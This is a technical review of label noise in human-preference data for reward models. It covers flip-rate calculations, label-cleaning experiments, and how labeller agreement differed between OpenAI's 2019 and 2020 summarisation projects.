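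It is less certain that people would see the same improvement. The committee was trained on preference data, so where that data came from human labellers, it may have learned the errors it is supposed to detect. Some of the data came from AI judges instead, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and those judges have their own biases. If the committee's models share a bias towards long answers, the cleaning will reverse the labels of people who rightly preferred a short one. A judge such as GPT-4o may have the same bias and rate the result more highly. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose, from 72% to 83%, but Yeh and colleagues appear to have scored each model on its own dataset's test set, and a dataset is easier to predict once a committee has decided its hard cases.

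The new human labels partly address this objection. Where no model had supported the original label, the three labellers mostly sided with the committee, so unanimous rejection seems to be a good sign of a mistake. But about a third of the examined cases had another cause, so unanimous rejection does not justify reversing every such label. Yeh and colleagues also suggest sending labels back to the labeller when all the models reject them, and adding a "both are bad" option so that nobody has to guess. These measures cost more than automatic cleaning, but they leave the decision with a person.

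## How much do wrong labels harm the reward model, and does cleaning help?

A reward model can learn to rank two answers correctly even when many of its labels are wrong, if the errors are random and the developer has enough labels. Developers can try to clean their data, but in one benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, the trained system scored worse after cleaning more often than it scored better.

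### The cost of a random flip

Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and slips then reverse a share e of the labels, whatever the answers are. The share of recorded labels that favour A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so that q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

The flips multiply A's lead by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead as long as e is below 50%. If A would win 60% of careful choices and 10% of the labels flip, A still wins 58% of the recorded choices.

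A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. When two answers are close, the recorded share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) for n labels, with or without flips. To be equally certain of the order, we need to reduce the standard error by the same factor as the lead, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with clean data | What 10,000 labels are worth in clean ones |
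|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 8,100 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 25% | 4 times | 2,500 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 400 |

A developer can use these figures to decide how much to spend on quality control. Cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% is worth as much as buying 78% more labels.

The e in this rule covers only errors that are equally likely on every comparison. Close-call errors are already part of p, so a developer who infers from an agreement rate that each labeller is wrong 17% of the time should not use 17% as e. The rule also applies only to near-even comparisons. With β = 1 and 10% flips, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.8. No gap can look larger than 2.2, because even an answer that careful labellers would always choose loses 10% of its comparisons. If careful labellers would choose A 95% of the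 time, measuring that preference to a given precision takes about four times as many labels with the flips as without, although a handful is still enough to tell which answer is better.

Systematic errors don't follow the rule, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them. Suppose labellers overvalue the longer of two answers by 0.5, and the longer answer is really worse by 0.3. With β = 1, they choose it 55% of the time. A few dozen labels might leave the order unclear, but ten thousand would rank the worse answer first. A low overall error rate gives little protection. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the developer loses about a fifth of the data's value, but if the same 5% are wrong because labellers always mistake invented citations for real ones, the reward model learns to reward invented citations.

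### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Wu randomly swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF. The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels. In the smaller of two networks, with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

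Reward margins shrank much faster. In the smaller network, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in a network with two billion parameters. The flip rule predicts that small gaps halve at 25% and large gaps earlier, so the larger network's margin shrank more slowly than predicted. Wu suspects that larger networks tolerate more noise, but two networks are too few to establish this.

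Although accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were swapped, the reward model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would presumably happen between any two training runs, even with the same labels.

The correlation between answer length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. This is probably in part because length is easy to detect even in noisy data, whereas subtler qualities need more labels. The network or the training procedure must also contribute, because the network trained with 50% of labels swapped still tended to rank longer answers higher, although those labels carried no information about length.

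Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the order of 40% of test pairs in the smaller network. Swapping those with the largest margins changed only 23%, close to the 20% for random swaps. This result is puzzling and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the standard loss, a label that contradicts a large margin affects the scores most, so swapping the clearest pairs should do the most damage.

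People make most of their mistakes on close calls, so randomly swapping labels does not imitate human error. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated labellers who also err mostly on close calls. They took the "true" values from an existing reward model and generated labels with the choice rule. The share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5% as β rose from 0.5 to 10. At each error level, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and two classifiers on 40,000 labels. The classifiers predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. They then used each model to pick the best of 500 answers.

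The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. If human labellers are wrong at least 17% of the time, as 72% agreement suggests under the simple model, ordinary preference data falls in the range where the classifiers did well. However, these were small models working from fixed numerical summaries of each answer, so the result may not carry over to reward models made by retraining a whole language model.

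### What held-out accuracy can hide

Developers usually check a reward model on labelled pairs that they kept out of training. Accuracy on these pairs depends only on whether the model orders each pair correctly, so it doesn't show shrinking margins. The test labels also contain errors. If a reward model orders a share a of the pairs correctly and the test labels have flip rate e, it matches a share e + (1 − 2e)a of the labels. With 20% flips, a reward model that is 90% accurate scores 74% and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six. Systematic errors are more misleading, because a reward model that has learned the labellers' bias towards long answers scores higher on test labels with the same bias.

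Even perfect test labels cover only the kinds of output in the dataset, and training pushes a system towards outputs that the dataset may not contain. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots whose true reward was known. One robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons ordered 97.6% of the test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In most training examples, the spoon approached from in front of the patient. The reward model had learned that moving further in that direction was always better, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

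Labelling errors made such failures worse without lowering test accuracy much. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect labeller, including one who flipped 10% of labels at random and one who followed the softmax rule with β = 1. The softmax labeller's reward models were at least as accurate on the test set as those trained on error-free labels, but robots trained on them performed far worse. On the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels in situations covered by the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that the trained robots reached (0.164 against 0.130).

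Adding more labels with a similar error rate could also hurt. In one comparison, performance fell when the number of labels rose from 7,140 to 52,326, with just under 3% wrong in both datasets. This is consistent with the flip rule, which concerns how well a reward model learns to order pairs like those in the data, not what happens when a robot encounters situations outside that data. Noise may not be the main cause of the drop. In the same study, when the number of error-free labels rose by the same amount, the true reward of a robot arm learning to reach a target also fell, from −11.9 to −42.7, although the arm reached the target slightly more often.

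Wu found something similar in a language model. For 200 prompts, the reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers, and the model trained on unaltered labels scored the choice. The benefit of choosing shrank as the noise increased and vanished with 50% of labels swapped. But each reward model's own scores rose as it had more answers to choose from, even when it was trained on pure noise, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

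### How much of the common data is wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate the noise in five public datasets. Cleanlab trains a classifier on the data and flags labels where the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
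| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means the label is hard to predict from the answer, which can happen for many reasons besides a mistake. The data's format probably explains much of the 39% flagged in HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in that dataset, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so they seem to have treated each answer separately, as either preferred or rejected. A good answer that lost to an even better one would then be labelled as bad, and a classifier that sees only that answer would reasonably predict the opposite label. The three datasets with low rates have scores for individual answers, so they don't have this problem.

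Other estimates for HH-RLHF are lower and vary widely. The six-source study suggested about 4.5%, counting only the most glaring mistakes. Wu puts the noise at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between labellers and Anthropic's researchers. Applying the simple agreement formula to that 63% would give about 25%. These methods measure different things, and none separates error from differences of taste across the whole dataset.

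A low flag rate does not guarantee quality either. If labellers all make the same mistake, the classifier learns that mistake and does not flag it. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback's ratings, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Keep, remove or reverse?

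Once a method has flagged some labels, the developer can keep, remove or reverse them. The flip rule gives a rough idea of which is best. A dataset of n labels is worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones, where e is here the average error rate. Suppose a cleaning method flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels, and 10% of the other 9,000 are wrong.

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Leave alone | Remove | Reverse |
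|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5,776 | 5,760 | 4,624 |
| 64% | 4,789 | 5,760 | 5,595 |
| 90% | 4,096 | 5,760 | 6,400 |

The 64% in the middle row comes from the six-source study, where that share of the labels that no reward model supported were plain mistakes. Even with this strict test, removing the flagged labels works slightly better than reversing them. Reversing is best only when more than about 70% of the flagged labels are wrong, and leaving them unchanged is best when fewer than about 30% are.

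The best available test broadly agrees. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets. On each version they trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. A further reward model then scored the answers of the trained systems. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

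| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse those labels | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
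| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep 6,000 varied prompts, ignoring labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Cleaning raised the average score in 22 of 52 cases (13 methods on four datasets). Five of the methods had two versions, one that removed labels and one that reversed them. Removing scored higher than reversing in 16 of 20 comparisons, and reversing scored higher than no cleaning in only three of the 20. Removing the labels that most of the six reward models rejected gave the highest score on every dataset.

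That method's success is less impressive than it looks, because a reward model is likely to favour data that other reward models have selected. When GPT-4o compared the same systems directly with the uncleaned version, it ranked this method first only on HelpSteer2. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, it ranked a system trained on the 6,000 most complex prompts higher, and those prompts were chosen without using the labels. So some of the gains from cleaning may come from better prompts rather than fewer wrong labels.

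The results for PKU-SafeRLHF also look unstable. Removing only the labels that all six reward models rejected cut the score almost in half, but removing a larger set that includes them raised it by a third. It is hard to think of a property of the labels that would produce both effects, so chance differences between training runs may account for a good part of the table. For the methods that remove or reverse a fixed percentage of labels, Yeh and Li also reported the best result from four percentages, which biases their scores upward.

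### Allowing for errors during training

Instead of changing the labels, a developer can build the errors into the loss. If the flip rate is known, the reward model should make the recorded choices probable after allowing for flips:

L = −(1/n) Σ log(e + (1 − 2e) σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))).

Suppose a labeller clicks on the wrong side and the reward model correctly scores the recorded winner 5 points below the recorded loser. The standard loss is 5.0. The corrected loss with e = 10% is 2.25 and can never exceed 2.3, so one bad click has less influence. The correction also stops the margins from shrinking. But it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed, so the developer still needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The correction also relies on a good estimate of e and treats all comparisons as equally error-prone.

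Pan and colleagues propose a method that needs no formula for the errors. It matches each label to the reward model's predictions for answers with similar content and leaves out a fixed share of labels that match badly. They flipped 20% of the training labels in the three datasets with low flag rates and compared 16 noise-robust methods, including their own, with ordinary training. All 16 predicted the unaltered test labels better than ordinary training did. On HelpSteer, the new method raised the share of variation explained in the test labels from 9% to 31%. The gains were smaller on UltraFeedback (from 40% to 46%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (from 64% to 77%).

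When Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was trained with the new reward model, its share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a harder set. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the answers were safe.

This is good evidence that such methods help when labels are flipped at random at a known rate, which is the easiest case. The method assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle when the errors form a consistent pattern. It also requires choosing how many labels to leave out. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, which Pan and colleagues estimated with Cleanlab. For HH-RLHF, this would mean ignoring 39% of the data, and most of that 39% may be good.

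### Are hard cases worth keeping?

In the calculations so far, all comparisons count as equally useful, but cleaning methods mostly flag the hard ones. Researchers disagree about whether developers should want hard comparisons in their data.

Some theory supports dropping them. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the reward model scores highest instead of the best one. They proved that regret is at most a constant times the reward model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when labellers rarely split evenly over the best answer. If the squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit on regret falls by a factor of 10 when α = 0 and by nearly 1,000 when α is close to 1. In a simulation, they replaced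 the choice probabilities for 10% to 80% of comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%, and regret rose with the share replaced.

Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Their simulation doesn't really support this, because its random values were unrelated to the true rewards. In real data, an even split often correctly indicates that the two answers are about equally good.

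A direct test favours keeping comparisons with a mixture of high and low agreement between labellers. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the full dataset's range of agreement, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the full range was the most accurate on 1,267 test comparisons, ahead of the one trained on high agreement, and the low-agreement set did clearly worst. Their explanation for the high-agreement result is that labellers agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and such pairs teach only superficial differences. OpenAI's team had reported in 2020 that filtering usually hurt.

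The advantage depended on what Gooding and Mansoor measured. They also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

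Training on the full range of agreement gave the best correlations for coherence and relevance, but training on high-agreement comparisons was far better for factual consistency. Both averaged 0.57 over the four qualities, while the random sample averaged 0.63. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which may have favoured training sets with a similar mix. Still, these results give no evidence that a developer gains by keeping only the comparisons on which labellers agree.

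A developer also shouldn't collect only comparisons between answers of similar quality. When Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and compared only the two in the middle of the ranking, the resulting reward models often failed to improve the choice of answers. Comparing the best answer with the worst largely avoided the problem, as did comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in value. But the labeller in these simulations was a reward model, and a person may find it hard to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good essay.

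The right treatment for a flagged label therefore depends on why it looks wrong. Removing it makes sense if the labeller was clicking at random or both answers were too poor to compare. If labellers understood the task but differ in taste, removing the minority's labels deletes real preferences, even though the data looks cleaner. Reducing the weight of labels that are only doubtful is a reasonable compromise. Under the flip rule, a label with a 25% chance of being wrong is still worth a quarter of a clean one. At 40%, it is worth only 4% of a clean one, so the developer loses little by dropping it.

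Relabelling flagged pairs is harder to justify than it seems, because if they were no more useful than other pairs, the developer could remove them and spend the same money labelling new ones. Relabelling is worth the money when the hard pairs cover something missing from the rest of the data, such as subtle factual errors, and the new labeller has something the first didn't, such as more time, a source to check or a clearer instruction.

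## What did the first language-model experiments find about four-way choices and unclear tasks?

OpenAI researchers ran two early experiments in training language models on human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs, and the labellers often disagreed with the researchers. Agreement was much higher in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to pick the better of two. The figures suggest that this was due more to the training and clearer standards labellers received in 2020 than to the smaller choice set.

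### Four outputs for one reading

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), is named after the short summaries people add to their own posts. Labellers working through the data company Scale AI saw each prompt with four outputs and picked the best. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices with a softmax loss over all four outputs.

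Labellers were shown four options so that the time spent reading each prompt was spread over more of them. A Reddit post could be 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a summary 75. A labeller therefore read up to 650 tokens to compare two summaries and up to 800 to compare four, so doubling the options added less than a quarter to the reading. The saving was smaller for the book passages, which were at most 64 tokens long with continuations of about 24, because going from two options to four added about 43% to the reading.

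In an earlier version of the project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label. They dropped the ratings because they could not easily tell how well a labeller was doing. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust their scores before comparing them. When most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, as labellers got used to the changing outputs.

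Ratings don't always do worse than comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare the same translations in pairs. Chance-corrected agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, and adjusting for each student's average and spread raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. Students who answered questions twice were more consistent with themselves on comparisons (0.51) than on ratings (0.40), but with so few people the difference could be chance. The translations came from two fixed systems, so the students had no improving outputs to get used to, which may be why ratings worked better for Kreutzer and colleagues than for OpenAI.

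### Who agreed with whom

To check the quality of the four-way labels, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions that five labellers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered each one as well. They did this for the cheerful continuations ("sentiment") and the Reddit summaries:

| Chance of picking the same option out of four | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 25% | 25% |
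| Two labellers | 38% ± 2% | 46% ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% ± 5% | 38% ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5% | 61% ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but this table, from its appendix, gives them as the agreement between pairs of labellers. The table is probably right, because it reports each kind of pair separately, with a margin of error.

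The researchers had designed the task and were trying to answer consistently, but they still disagreed on nearly two in five questions. The four outputs came from a single model and were often similar, so many of these questions were hard to decide.

The labellers might simply have been less careful versions of the researchers. Suppose a labeller chooses as a researcher would with some fixed probability, and otherwise picks at random. The chance-corrected agreement between a researcher and a labeller should then be the geometric mean of the figures for two researchers and for two labellers. For Reddit summaries this is

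√(0.48 × 0.28) ≈ 0.37,

or 52% before the correction. The actual figure was 38%. For sentiment the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the actual 44%. So the sentiment labels look like a noisier version of the researchers' own. On summaries, the labellers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not.

The noisy sentiment labels still worked well. In 88% of cases, labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on only 5,000 of these labels to those from the original GPT-2. Using 20,000 labels gave no clear improvement. One would expect these results if the errors were mostly random. On summaries, the model learned something from 60,000 labels that the researchers had not wanted.

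### The copying shortcut

After training on 60,000 labels, the summarising model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, slightly more.

The instructions partly explain this. The researchers told labellers to mark down a summary that included information that was not in the text, but gave them no rule against copying. Copying is also an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found only supported statements in 26 from the copying model, compared with eight from a model trained on human-written summaries. A labeller who cared mostly about accuracy could reasonably have chosen the copied text.

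The researchers considered the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred the first three sentences. In OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers suggest that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

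The agreement figures are consistent with a shared shortcut, but they don't show that the shortcut was favouring copied sentences. The 100 questions used outputs from the original GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts, so labellers seldom had a copied sentence to choose. They may instead have favoured summaries that stuck closely to the wording of the post.

Scale's quality control could also have led labellers to apply the same standard. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected questions on which they agreed. It then mixed these questions into the work of a larger group of freelancers and dropped anyone who did badly on them. If the trusted labellers had misunderstood what the researchers wanted, this process would have kept freelancers who made the same mistake.

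Checking whether labellers agree would not reliably catch a shortcut like this. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them. People who read less of an answer did not disagree more with other labellers.

Part of the conflict over news summaries may not have been the labellers' fault. When labellers in the 2020 project also preferred the opening sentences of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 of their judgements. In 20 of these, the labeller had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers would see the headline, and ten included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been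 reasonable.

The evidence that labellers used a shortcut is stronger for Reddit posts. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020, trained labellers gave simple copying methods poor scores. The comparison is inexact because the 2020 project removed many low-quality posts and summaries from the dataset.

### Why more labels don't cure ambiguity

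Suppose one summary misses the main point of a post and another includes it but invents a detail. A labeller may see both faults and still not know which is worse. Ziegler and colleagues found such trade-offs difficult themselves, and thought these trade-offs made it hard even for honest people to label consistently.

The researchers considered collecting more labels and averaging them, but argued that this would not solve every practical problem. Averaging over many labellers gives a precise estimate of how labellers weigh omissions against inventions, but the developer may want to weigh them differently. It also doesn't help the developer spot bad labellers quickly, because someone who carefully applies different weights can have the same low agreement rate as someone who clicks at random.

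They proposed asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real. The developer could then check labels more easily, because it is usually possible to establish whether a summary invents a detail, while whether the invention matters more than an omission depends on how the faults are weighted. But writing a description takes longer than clicking, and somebody still has to turn the descriptions into a reward. If every summary has some fault, that step again requires weighting the faults.

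The 2019 project did not test this idea. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) later collected similar data for Reddit posts, asking labellers to compare two summaries, write feedback on a summary and write an ideal summary themselves. On a trial set of ten posts, 17 labellers agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and with one another 70% of the time. These figures cover only the comparisons, so they do not show whether people agree more about faults than about which summary is better.

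### Two options and trained labellers

According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post about its 2020 project, labellers in the earlier work often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average. For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers. They then wrote instructions listing six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts had listed three good features and one bad one, without ranking them.

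New labellers went through paid training. On some questions, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers then answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep comparing them.

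The task also changed. Labellers now saw two summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean before reading the post. This exposed unclear wording that a reader who already knew the post might miss. It probably also made copying a less attractive shortcut, because a sentence taken from the middle of a post often makes little sense alone. Labellers then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

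The 2019 project collected labels continuously while the model trained. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return each label, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, some of that person's work might already have been used to train the reward model. In 2020 the labels came in large batches, which left time to check them.

The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects, with chance-corrected figures in brackets. The 2020 figures are for pairs of summaries written by one model, and the figures involving researchers leave out questions on which either person expressed no preference.

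| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two labellers | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |

If people were much more consistent with two options than with four, the researchers should have become more consistent too. Their raw agreement with each other rose by 12 points, but after correcting for chance it barely changed, while corrected agreement between researchers and labellers more than tripled. Labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, but this is probably chance, since the researchers' 73% agreement has a margin of ±4 points.

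The labellers' standard also seems to have changed. In 2019 labellers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, but in 2020 the reverse was true. Showing fewer options could reduce random mistakes, but it is hard to see why it would lead labellers to adopt the researchers' standard, as the training and feedback were meant to do.

Data on copying support this. In comparisons of two summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred the one that shared more of its wording with the post 58% of the time, and researchers did so 62% of the time. Labellers therefore no longer favoured copying more than researchers did.

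### How far the comparison can be trusted

These figures do not rule out some benefit from showing fewer options. The two corrected figures for researchers are each uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08, so the researchers' consistency could have risen or fallen noticeably. The correction can also favour four-way questions if one option clearly stands out, which would hide an improvement. Hurried labellers may also benefit more than researchers from a shorter list. But any such effect would have to be very large, and almost confined to labellers, to explain a rise from 0.17 to 0.54.

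It is harder to say which of the other changes mattered. Between the two projects, OpenAI changed the instructions, training, pay, recruitment and timing, as well as the number of options. The 2020 summaries also came from a larger model that had already learned from human-written summaries, whereas the 2019 questions used summaries from the original GPT-2, which were accurate only about a fifth of the time. Leaving out questions on which someone had no preference presumably raised the 2020 figures too.

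In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asks whether anyone had tested the claim that collecting labels offline was better than collecting them online. The paper has no experiment that isolates this change or any of the other changes to the labelling.

The quality of the final summaries is even less useful for judging the labels. Commenters in a LessWrong forum discussion titled *on learning to summarize* attributed the improvement to both better labels and larger models. Learning from human-written summaries first also made a difference. In 2019, a model that did this before learning from the same kind of four-way labels copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 71% without that first step. The 2020 models all had that first step, so they might have copied less even with the old labels.

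OpenAI stayed in close contact with its labellers for InstructGPT, but the results were less clear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Labellers evidently did not need screening to agree. The 2019 summaries had already shown that such agreement is a poor guide to whether labellers are judging what the developer intended.

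### Majorities, discussion and filtering

In the 2020 data, a single labeller agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77% of the time, on the questions that enough people had answered. Across the training data, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

As before, if errors are independent and equally likely on every question, 72% agreement implies that each labeller or researcher is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three 92%. The majority should then agree with a researcher at a rate of

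0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78.

The predicted 78% is close to the actual 77%. Accuracy also improves more than agreement does, because the researcher's own mistakes lower the agreement rate. Under these assumptions, a majority that agrees with researchers 77% of the time is right about 91% of the time, so taking three votes nearly halves the errors.

This is decent evidence that much of the remaining disagreement behaved like independent noise. If everybody had known the answer to some questions and guessed on the rest, a majority vote would have done no better than one person. But the test cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share. For example, labellers in this project tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models wrote summaries of nearly the maximum length.

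Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison anyway, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

Discussion had a larger effect than voting. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* argues that people can generally resolve disagreements that come from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and most of the researchers' disagreements seem to have been of this kind. The 95% may overstate how much they agreed, since people sometimes give way in a discussion without changing their minds.

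Some questions remained hard even with the ranked criteria. In one Reddit post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worried about crying while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dress and her problems with the bridal party, but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offence. Labellers preferred the first by four to three. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy, which favours the first summary, but also stated that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another.

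Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels that seemed least reliable, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. This fits the flip rule, under which doubtful labels still carry some information. These labellers had all passed the initial training, though, so the result may not hold for an unscreened crowd.

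## How much does each extra option tell the reward model?

In 2019, OpenAI showed labellers four summaries at a time to get more information from each reading of a post. Under the standard choice rule, picking the best of four nearly equal options gives the reward model only about as much information as 1.5 separate comparisons, and it takes longer than one comparison. Ranking the same four gives almost as much information as four comparisons. Larger sets also introduce errors, because similar options and options the labeller never read can lead the reward model to prefer the wrong kind of answer.

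### Information per minute

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice from K options has K possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ K bits. That is 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four and 2.8 bits for seven. A full ranking of K options has K! orders, so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits, or 1, 4.6 and 12.3 bits for the same three sizes. Errors reduce these limits a lot. With a flip rate of 25%, a choice between two options carries at most 0.19 bits instead of 1.

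Time matters too. Take an illustrative labeller who needs 60 seconds to read a prompt and 20 seconds for each response. A two-way question gives one comparison in 100 seconds. A best-of-four choice takes 140 seconds and gives three comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others. Suppose the flip rate on two-way questions is 25%. By the flip-rate rule, four options stay ahead as long as

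(3/140)(1 − 2e)² > (1/100)(1 − 2 × 0.25)²,

where e is the flip rate per comparison in the four-way choice. This holds until e passes about 33%.

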